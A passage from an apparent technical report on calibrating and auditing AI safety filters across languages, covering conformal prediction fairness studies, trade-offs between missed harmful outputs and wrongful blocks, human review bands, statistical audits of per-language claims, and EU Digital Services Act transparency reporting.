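More computation can sometimes help. When Bista and colleagues scored emails with GPT-4o at a setting that made its output random, a single run caught 28.5% of bad emails, while the average of three runs caught 73.2%. Both methods flagged about 0.5% of legitimate emails. Averaging gave finer scores but took three times the computation, and it is unlikely to help much if a model can't interpret a language.

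### An experiment on unequal help

Researchers have argued about this problem mainly for prediction sets, in which a model lists several possible answers. Coverage is the share of lists that contain the right answer, and equalised coverage means the same coverage in every group. When a model's predictions are uncertain for a group, it reaches the coverage target by listing more answers, much as a filter meets a miss-rate limit by blocking more.

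Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, tested how useful such lists are to people. They recruited 600 participants online and assigned 200 to each of three tasks: naming someone's occupation from a photograph shown for one second, naming it from a short biography, or naming the emotion in a voice recording. In each task, 50 people worked without help and 150 saw lists from a model, 50 for each of three ways of making them:

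- one conformal threshold for everyone;
- a separate threshold for each age group or gender of the people in the data;
- a non-conformal method that fixes the average length of the lists.

All the lists aimed for 90% coverage. Participants answered 50 questions each, after 20 for practice. For every group, the researchers estimated how much the lists raised the odds of a right answer, then divided the largest improvement by the smallest. A ratio of 1 means that the lists helped all groups equally. Changing from one threshold to separate ones had these effects:

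| Task | Largest gap in coverage | Largest gap in average list length | Benefit ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, four age groups | 11.4 → 2.6 points | 0.75 → 3.16 answers | 1.26 → 1.51 |
| Biographies, two genders | 2.7 → 0.0 points | 0.03 → 0.43 answers | 1.12 → 1.33 |
| Voices, two genders | 3.9 → 0.6 points | 0.07 → 0.71 answers | 1.01 → 1.28 |

Separate thresholds made coverage more equal but benefits less equal in all three tasks. For photographs, they raised the odds of a correct answer by 37% when the person pictured was young. When the person was older, the odds were 9% lower than without any help, although that drop was not statistically significant.

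Cresswell and colleagues recommend equalising list lengths instead. Their evidence is correlational, since none of the methods was designed to do this. One result also counts against the recommendation. For biographies, the non-conformal method had a list-length gap of only 0.01, but its benefit ratio was 1.34, slightly worse than with separate thresholds. The ratio is only descriptive, and chance alone tends to push it above 1 because it compares the most and least helped groups.

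*Beyond Procedure* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, replaced the human participants with AI models. Separate thresholds again made benefits less equal on all three tasks, but the sizes of the effects differed widely from the human results. For voices, the benefit ratio rose from 1.11 to 1.79. Across five calibration methods and four datasets, benefits tended to be more equal when gaps in list length were smaller, but less equal when gaps in coverage were smaller.

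Liu and colleagues advise against calibrating by demographic group and favour clustering by the correct label. A filter has only two labels, harmful and harmless, so following this advice would again mean using one threshold for harmful outputs in every language, and the filter would again have more misses in the language where it is weaker.

### The case for equal coverage

Romano, Barber and colleagues (2020), in *With Malice Towards None*, proposed equalised coverage to give decision makers honest information about uncertainty while leaving the choice of policy to them. They tested it on survey data from 15,656 people, predicting a range for each person's use of medical services. With one threshold, the ranges were equally wide on average, but they contained the true value for 92.0% of non-white people and 87.1% of white people. With separate thresholds, they contained it for about 90%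 of people in both groups, and the ranges for white people were 15% wider.

Romano and colleagues expected the objection that unequal widths are unfair. They reply that the difference shows where a model performs poorly, and that hiding it would remove the reason to collect more data or find better features. In their own results, a prediction method that adapts to the variability of each person's outcome shortened the ranges by 8% for non-white people and 2% for white people, while keeping coverage at 90%.

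This reply is stronger for content filters than for prediction sets. Users report wrongful blocks more readily than misses, so a weakness that appears as over-blocking is easier to find. A miss also does more damage than a prediction set that omits the right answer, because the person using the set can still overrule it. But exposing the weakness helps speakers of the language the filter handles less well only if the operator then improves the filter.

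Later work has narrowed the disagreement. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), including Cresswell, prove in *On the Burden of Achieving Fairness in Conformal Prediction* that equal coverage and equal average list length generally can't both hold when groups have different score distributions. How the thresholds are calibrated determines which of the two differs between groups. The conflict can be small, though. Giving each group its own threshold typically changed its average list length by 0.17 answers for photographs and 0.005 for biographies.

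The same team then tried to reduce inequality within each group. In *Tilted Mondrian*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) adjust scores within finer categories, such as women and men in the same occupation, while keeping the coverage guarantee for each group as a whole. In *Fair Conformal Classification via Learning Representation-Based Groups*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) still call equalised coverage a "pragmatic compromise" and look for the badly served groups that need it most.

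*Tilted Mondrian* also warns that overall comparisons can mislead when groups differ in composition. Suppose a filter blocks 2% of harmless chat and 40% of harmless chemistry answers in one language, and 3% and 50% in another. If chemistry makes up 20% of harmless outputs in the first language and 5% in the second, with chat making up the rest, the overall over-blocking rates are 9.6% and 5.4%. The filter blocks a larger share of harmless outputs on both topics in the second language, but its speakers seem better off overall because chemistry is less common there. An operator should compare languages topic by topic, or average each language's rates over the same mix of topics.

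Older definitions of fairness don't determine which error to equalise. *Equal Opportunity of Coverage in Fair Regression* (2023) proposes equal coverage among people with the same true label. For a filter, that would mean equal miss rates among harmful outputs and equal over-blocking rates among harmless ones. With gaps of 3 and 1.5, an operator could achieve both only by deliberately making the filter worse in the stronger language, or by blocking everything or nothing in both.

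### Limiting wrongful blocks instead

An operator can also turn the guarantee around and limit over-blocking. *ConformalGuard*, the email study by Bista and colleagues, does this by calibrating on legitimate emails only. For a new email with score $s$, it computes

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of legitimate calibration emails scoring at least } s}{n+1}$$

and intervenes if $p$ is at or below the target. With 2,000 legitimate emails and a 1% target, it can act on an email only if at most 19 of the 2,000 scored as high. If legitimate emails are exchangeable, the average false positive rate is then at most 1%.

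The table compares this with a threshold tuned on separate validation data for the same target. Recall is the share of bad emails caught.

| Scoring model | False positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on these email collections | 0.008 → 0.006 | 0.996 → 0.995 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, without training on them | 0.040 → 0.008 | 0.938 → 0.875 |
| GPT-4o, without training on them | 0.015 → 0.001 | 0.887 → 0.564 |

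The 1% limit barely reduced BERT's detection of bad emails because its scores separated the two kinds of email well. The same limit made GPT-4o miss nearly half of the bad emails, and Bista and colleagues say they would reject that model for this use. The comparison may overstate BERT's advantage, since the email collections differ in ways that a trained model can exploit.

Capping over-blocking takes far less labelling than limiting misses. If 1% of outputs are harmful, a 1% cap on over-blocking requires at least 99 harmless outputs, which take about 100 reviews to find, while a 1% limit on misses requires at least 99 harmful outputs, which take about 9,900. The cap also stays valid when new jailbreaks appear, because they change only the harmful outputs, but it doesn't limit how much harm gets through the filter.

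The same idea works for systems that steer a model while it writes. In *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) forbid any next token (roughly, a word) that would push the chance of a safe final answer below a cut-off $c$. If an unsteered model answers every prompt safely 95% of the time and $c$ is 0.5, then under their bound steering would disturb at most 5.3% of the answers that would have been safe anyway. The bound assumes that the system knows the true chances, but it has to estimate them, so the researchers set the cut-off using conformal risk control on safe answers.

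### When both limits can hold

To limit misses to $\alpha$ and over-blocking to $\beta$, the operator needs a threshold low enough to catch a share $1-\alpha$ of harmful outputs and high enough to pass a share $1-\beta$ of harmless ones. With normal scores, such a threshold exists only if

$$d \ge z_\alpha + z_\beta.$$

Keeping both error rates within 5% requires a gap of at least 3.29, which neither language has. Relaxing the over-blocking limit to 10% lowers the required gap to 2.93, which only the stronger language meets. Keeping both error rates within 1% requires a gap of at least 4.65.

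The operator can check this without assuming that scores are normally distributed. For each language, conformal risk control on harmful examples gives the highest threshold that meets the miss limit. The same method on harmless examples gives the lowest threshold that meets the over-blocking limit. If the miss threshold is at least as high as the over-blocking threshold, any value from one to the other satisfies both limits. Otherwise, the filter can't automatically decide on content that scores between the two thresholds without breaking a limit.

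### Sending the doubtful band to people

The filter can pass outputs below the band, block those above it and send the rest to reviewers. The automatic decisions then stay within both limits. With 5% limits, reviewers get 3.8% of outputs in the stronger language and 50.8% in the weaker one.

*ConformalGuard* has several such tiers. It clears emails with $p$ above 0.10, sends those between 0.01 and 0.10 to an analyst and those between 0.005 and 0.01 to a specialist, and blocks the rest automatically. At most 10% of legitimate emails should therefore be reviewed or blocked, and at most 0.5% should be blocked automatically. With Claude's scores, the system automatically blocked 73% of bad emails, sent 24% to people and cleared 3%. The calibration used only legitimate emails, so it doesn't guarantee a limit on the share of bad emails cleared.

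Reviewers may not have time to check every output in the band. *Who Should Predict?* (2023) allows a cap on the share of cases that a system sends to people. *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (2018) suggests either minimising that share overall or equalising it across groups. Equal shares would help the weaker language only slightly here. If reviewers saw only 3.8% of its outputs and the filter still missed 5% of the harmful ones, over-blocking would fall from 55.8% to 52%.

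Reviewers also make mistakes, which matter most where the band is wide. If they pass 10% of the harmful outputs they see, the total miss rate rises from 5% to 5.4% in the stronger language and to 10.1% in the weaker one. To promise a total miss rate of 5%, the operator has to measure the reviewers' miss rate in each language and lower the threshold to allow for it.

Few users in a live chat will wait for a person to review an answer, and many would object to the review. The operator could instead use a slower guard model to check answers in the band, or replace them with answers from a less capable model, as Anthropic does with Fable 5. Wrongful blocks do less harm when the user gets a replacement answer, so the operator can accept more of them.

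### Choosing a policy for each group

For the two example languages, the main options compare as follows:

| Policy | Stronger language | Weaker language |
|---|---|---|
| Miss 5% in both | 8.8% of harmless outputs blocked | 55.8% of harmless outputs blocked |
| Miss 5% in the stronger, 20% in the weaker | 8.8% of harmless outputs blocked | 25.5% of harmless outputs blocked |
| Over-block 5% in both | 8.8% of harmful outputs missed | 55.8% of harmful outputs missed |
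| Limit both errors to 5% and review the band | 3.8% of outputs reviewed | 50.8% of outputs reviewed |

Equal miss rates make most sense for severe harms, such as instructions for weapons, because attackers could otherwise switch to a language with a looser limit. If this blocks too much harmless content, the operator can apply the strict threshold only to the relevant topics, provided the filter can recognise them reliably.

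The argument for different targets is that achieving the same miss rate requires blocking more harmless outputs in some languages. If 1% of outputs are harmful, lowering the threshold slightly from a 5% miss rate blocks about 153 more harmless outputs for each extra harmful one caught in the stronger language, and 379 in the weaker one. Suppose the operator considers one miss as bad as 100 wrongful blocks in either language. The combined harm from both errors is then lowest at a miss rate of 6.6% in the stronger language and 22.5% in the weaker one. This reasoning suits insults and other harms that attackers have little reason to move between languages. It also leaves speakers of the weaker language with more misses and more wrongful blocks, so an operator who adopts it should set a date for improving the filter.

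A cap on over-blocking suits mild harms and products where a refusal can do damage, such as a health service that answers urgent questions. It also suits a new language with many labelled harmless outputs and few harmful ones, since [a miss-rate guarantee](#) there might force the filter to block everything. The operator shouldn't describe the cap as a safety guarantee, because more than half of the harm could get through, as in the weaker language here.

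Human review is worthwhile where the band is narrow, or where both errors are serious and a delay is acceptable. For the weaker language, reviewers would have to read about half of all outputs, and people who can judge harm in that language may be hard to find. They might be more useful labelling training examples. If the gap grew from 1.5 to 2.5 as a result, the band would shrink from 50.8% of outputs to 14.6%.

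## Checking and reporting a per-group claim

Most people who rely on a filter see only a claim such as "at most 1% of harmful outputs pass in every supported language", not the filter's thresholds or calibration data. A customer, regulator or journalist deciding whether to believe such a claim can sometimes reject it by arithmetic, without testing the filter.

### What the claimant should disclose

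| Disclosure | What a reader can check with it |
|---|---|
| Definition of harm, and who applied it | Which policy the labels follow, and whether people or a model did the labelling |
| Denominator and unit | Whether the 1% is a share of harmful outputs, all outputs or conversations |
| Full list of groups, and when the operator fixed it | Whether the operator dropped groups that did badly |
| Labelled harmful examples in each group | Whether the group has enough data for the limit |
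| Dates of the data, and versions of the filter and the generating model | Whether the claim describes the product now in use |
| Type of guarantee | Whether it is an average or has a stated confidence, for each group or for all at once |
| Fallback for small groups | Whether the filter blocks everything there, or shares a threshold with other groups |
| Over-blocking rate in each group | Whether the filter meets the limit by refusing harmless requests |
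| Conditions for withdrawal | What evidence would make the operator retract the claim |

The quickest check is the number of harmful examples in each language. For a 1% miss-rate limit, each language needs at least 99 for an average guarantee, 299 for 95% confidence, and 597 for 95% confidence in all 20 languages at once if the claim covers 20.

The fallback matters because blocking everything in a language makes the claim true there. Speakers of that language would probably not call it "supported".

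### An audit of 300 harmful outputs

To test the claim in one language, an auditor draws fresh outputs at random, including those the filter blocked. People who can't see the filter's decisions label the outputs until they have found 300 harmful ones. The auditor rejects the claim if the filter passed seven or more of the 300.

If the true miss rate is $m$, the expected number of misses is $\lambda = 300m$. For rare events, the Poisson distribution gives a good approximation to the chance of exactly $k$ misses:

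$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k}{k!}.$$

Adding up the chances for seven or more gives:

| True miss rate | Expected misses | Chance that the auditor rejects the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 3% |
| 2% | 6 | 39% |
| 3% | 9 | 79% |
| 5% | 15 | 99% |

The audit is good at catching a filter that misses several times as much as promised, but it often passes one that misses twice as much, so passing is weak evidence for the claim. A filter with six misses passes, although its true miss rate could be nearly 4% (the upper 95% confidence bound). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the auditor would have to find no misses in the 300 items. A filter with a true miss rate of 0.1% would meet that standard about three times in four, and one with a rate of exactly 1% would meet it only one time in 20.

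Labelling mistakes can lead the auditor to the wrong verdict. If 1% of outputs are harmful, the auditor needs about 30,000 outputs to find 300 harmful ones. If labellers wrongly mark one harmless output in a thousand as harmful, they add about 30 false "harmful" outputs, most of which the filter will have rightly passed. Those would count as misses, and the auditor would reject a perfect filter. A second panel should relabel every apparent miss, mixed with other outputs so that the panel can't tell which ones count against the filter. The mix should include outputs that the first panel called harmless, because rechecking only the apparent misses can only help the claimant.

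The calculation also treats the 300 outputs as independent. If many come from the same conversation, the auditor should keep one per conversation and collect more from other conversations.

### Testing 20 languages at once

If the true miss rate is exactly 1% in all 20 languages, an auditor who runs the test in each one has a 49% chance of at least one rejection. A single rejection would lead the auditor to conclude wrongly that the claim about "every supported language" is false.

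The usual correction divides the permitted error among the tests. If the chance of any false rejection across 20 languages is set at 5%, each language gets 0.25%, which raises the rejection point from seven misses to ten. The chance of detecting a language with a 3% miss rate then drops from 79% to 41%. Doubling the sample to 600 harmful outputs per language and rejecting at 15 misses restores the 79%, but if only 1% of outputs are harmful, finding that many in all 20 languages would take about 1.2 million reviews.

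Auditing in two rounds requires less testing. The auditor runs the 300-output test in every language with the original limit of seven, repeats it on fresh outputs in the languages that failed, and rejects the claim only if a language fails twice. If the claim is true, the second round usually involves one language or none. This procedure has about a 2% chance of wrongly rejecting a true claim and a 63% chance of detecting a language with a 3% miss rate.

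A retest must cover only the languages that failed, and the auditor must set the retest rule beforehand. If the claimant can retry until the filter passes, a filter with a 3% miss rate has a 50% chance of passing at least one of three audits.

### When a language turns out to be at 1.3%

A filter that misses 4 of 300 harmful outputs has a measured miss rate of 1.3%, but a filter with a true rate of 1% would miss four or more about a third of the time. An auditor would need roughly 7,500 harmful outputs to tell the two rates apart reliably.

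A miss rate of 1.3% in one language doesn't refute an average guarantee of 1%, which limits the mean over many possible calibration sets. With 999 independent calibration examples and no tied scores, a sound procedure produces a threshold with a miss rate above 1.3% about one time in six. To challenge the guarantee, the auditor has to look at many calibrations together, such as those of 20 separately calibrated languages. If each language had 999 examples, the average of their true miss rates should be about 1%, with a standard deviation of 0.07 percentage points. An average of 1.3% over all 20 would be strong evidence against the claim.

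The same finding is evidence against a high-probability guarantee. At 95% confidence, either the operator was unlucky or an assumption failed, for example because the kinds of harm had changed since calibration. One language over the limit is unsurprising if the 95% applies to each of 20 languages separately, but suspicious if it applies to all 20 at once.

The seven-miss test needs similar care because its 3% error rate assumes that the threshold in use has a miss rate of at most 1%. An operator with an average guarantee promised only that the miss rate would be at most 1% on average. If it set the threshold at the lowest of 99 calibration scores, the filter fails the audit when the seven lowest of all 399 harmful scores, 99 from calibration and 300 from the audit, all come from the audit. That happens 13% of the time even when the operator did everything right.

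### Red-team results answer another question

Red-teamers attack a system to find its weaknesses. If they get 30 of 200 harmful outputs past a filter, its miss rate on ordinary traffic could still be under 1%, because they picked those outputs for their chance of getting through. A red team that finds nothing doesn't establish a 1% miss rate either.

A claim about attacks needs to be reported separately, with details such as how many people tried, for how long, in which languages and with what access to the filter. Combining attack results with results on ordinary outputs can hide a failure. If a filter misses 9 of 300 ordinary harmful outputs, its measured miss rate is 3%. If the operator adds 600 crude attacks and the filter catches all of them, the measured rate falls to 1%.

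### How claims go wrong

Choosing groups after seeing the results can hide a filter's failures. Suppose an operator runs the 300-output audit on 30 languages, and the true miss rate in each is 2%, twice the promised rate. About 18 languages will pass by luck. The operator can then list only those 18 as "supported" and truthfully report that every supported language passed. About seven of the 18 would fail a fresh audit. The list of groups therefore needs a date, to show that it was fixed before the audit.

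*Testing on the calibration data.* With 999 calibration examples and a 1% limit, the rule allows nine misses. An operator who measures the miss rate on the same 999 examples will get 0.9% for any filter without tied scores, even one that scores at random. HaloGuard's training on its own benchmark failures is a milder version of the same fault.

A judge built on the same model as the filter may miss the same harmful outputs. Suppose the filter catches 950 of 1,000 harmful outputs and misses 50. The judge flags all 950 but only 10 of the 50. The operator then counts 10 misses among 960 harmful outputs and reports a miss rate of about 1%, when the true rate is 5%. More machine labels won't reveal the error, so people have to label a random sample that includes outputs both models labelled harmless.

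A low miss rate in a pooled sample does not support a claim about all languages, because the miss rate in small languages can still be high. A pooled audit is unlikely to reveal this. If small languages supply 5% of harmful outputs, an audit of 300 harmful outputs would include only about 15 from all of them together.

### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (Regulation 2022/2065) requires some online platforms to publish error rates by language. Article 15 requires companies that moderate content automatically to report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated systems. Article 42 requires very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to give these indicators "broken down by each official language of the Member States", of which there are 24.

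*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (European Commission, 2024) provides the reporting templates, which the largest platforms first had to use for the second half of 2025. Platforms must report accuracy, precision (the share of removals that were correct) and recall (the share of violating content that the system caught), with separate rows for each classifier. Recall is one minus the miss rate, so readers can calculate the miss rate even though the templates list it only among optional examples. Platforms count an item in several languages under the language of the part that breaks the rules. If the violation is purely visual, they don't count the item under any language.

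The templates set no maximum error rate and have no field for the number of labelled examples, so a reader can't tell whether a recall of 95% in Maltese rests on 20 items or 20,000. The instructions specify recall "for automatically removed content", which is confusing because calculating recall also requires searching the content the system left up.

Davy argues in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* that the Act mostly requires counts, which can't show whether moderation works. In late 2024, Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in one quarter. Appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled, which suggests more wrongful removals without showing how many. The implementing regulation's templates name precision and recall but leave sampling and labelling to each platform, so Davy overstates the problem in writing that the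 regulation "did not touch on metric definitions".

### What the platforms published

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, checked the first reports in the new format. The miss rates below are one minus the recall that each platform reported for itself:

| Platform | Miss rate | Accuracy | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|
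| Facebook | 48% | 100% | All 24 languages |
| Instagram | 27% | 100% | All 24 languages |
| LinkedIn | 13% | 99% | 22 languages |
| Pinterest | 7% | 92% | None |
| TikTok | 6.2% | 91.8% | By country |
| Snapchat | 5% | 84% | By country |
| X | 1.4% | 98.8% | 7 languages |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 99.85% | 98.9% | By country |

(The paper is inconsistent about LinkedIn, which it also lists as reporting by country.)

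Facebook's row shows why accuracy is a poor substitute for the miss rate. If one post in 10,000 breaks the rules, a system that misses half of the violations can still classify 99.995% of posts correctly, which rounds to 100%.

The table can't be used to rank filters, because each platform decided what to sample and what to count as a violation, and a high miss rate may come from a more thorough search for missed content. YouTube's 99.85% looks more like the result of an unusual definition than a working system's real performance. Country figures can't replace language figures either, since one country can have several languages, and Belgium has three official ones. Snapchat explained that it generally doesn't track the language of content. *Trading nuance for scale?* points out that platforms don't have to report the language of the content they moderated, so outsiders can't get the missing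 language figures from the EU's public database of moderation decisions.

Before the new templates, Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) used an "automation overturn rate", the share of automatic removals that Meta later reversed. In the first half of 2025, the rate across 24 languages ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. The headline rate of 4.1% was lower than the rate in any of these languages, but it isn't comparable with them because it pooled Facebook with Instagram, while the language table covered only ordinary (unpaid) Facebook content.

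An overturn rate measures wrongful removals only roughly, and it doesn't measure misses. Meta notes that not all errors lead to a reversal. Irish had a low rate of 6.3%, but Meta listed no reviewers for Irish, so the low rate may simply mean that few people challenged or checked the removals. The European Commission reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed, but users choose which decisions to appeal, so this isn't the error rate for all decisions.

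Companies' public summaries tend to use pooled figures. TikTok (2025) announced an accuracy of 99.2% for the first half of 2025. Its figure for the next six months, reported in a new format, was 91.8%. The drop seems more likely to reflect a change in the calculation than a sudden decline in moderation. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives a global precision of about 91% for Facebook, so roughly one enforcement action in 11 was a mistake. That figure gives no upper bound on the miss rate in any language.

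### AI developers are mostly outside these rules

The Digital Services Act's language-reporting duty covers very large platforms, and building an AI model doesn't make a company one. The main exception to the Act's focus on platforms is ChatGPT, which the European Commission designated a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Its additional duties start in January 2027.

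Those duties may not include error rates by language. Article 42(2), as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, names only very large online platforms, whereas the next paragraph, on user numbers, also names search engines. It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the designation is based on 159.1 million users of the search function, and that the status of the chat function remains open. The Act's moderation reports concern content that users provide, so they do not easily apply to a filter on a model's own answers.

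The designation does require independent audits under Article 37. Zornetta (2026) considers these audits one of the Act's most significant innovations because outsiders have long been unable to verify platforms' disclosures. An auditor with access to ChatGPT's outputs could run the 300-output test in each language if the audit covered the filter.

Developers can also publish the figures voluntarily. Anthropic's figures for Fable 5's classifiers don't include a miss rate for any language, but Lenin and colleagues report HaloGuard's miss rates by language. Those rates come from a benchmark rather than live traffic, but they are specific enough to check a claim against. Even in English, HaloGuard had about 13 misses, nearly twice as many as needed to reject a claimed 1% miss rate.
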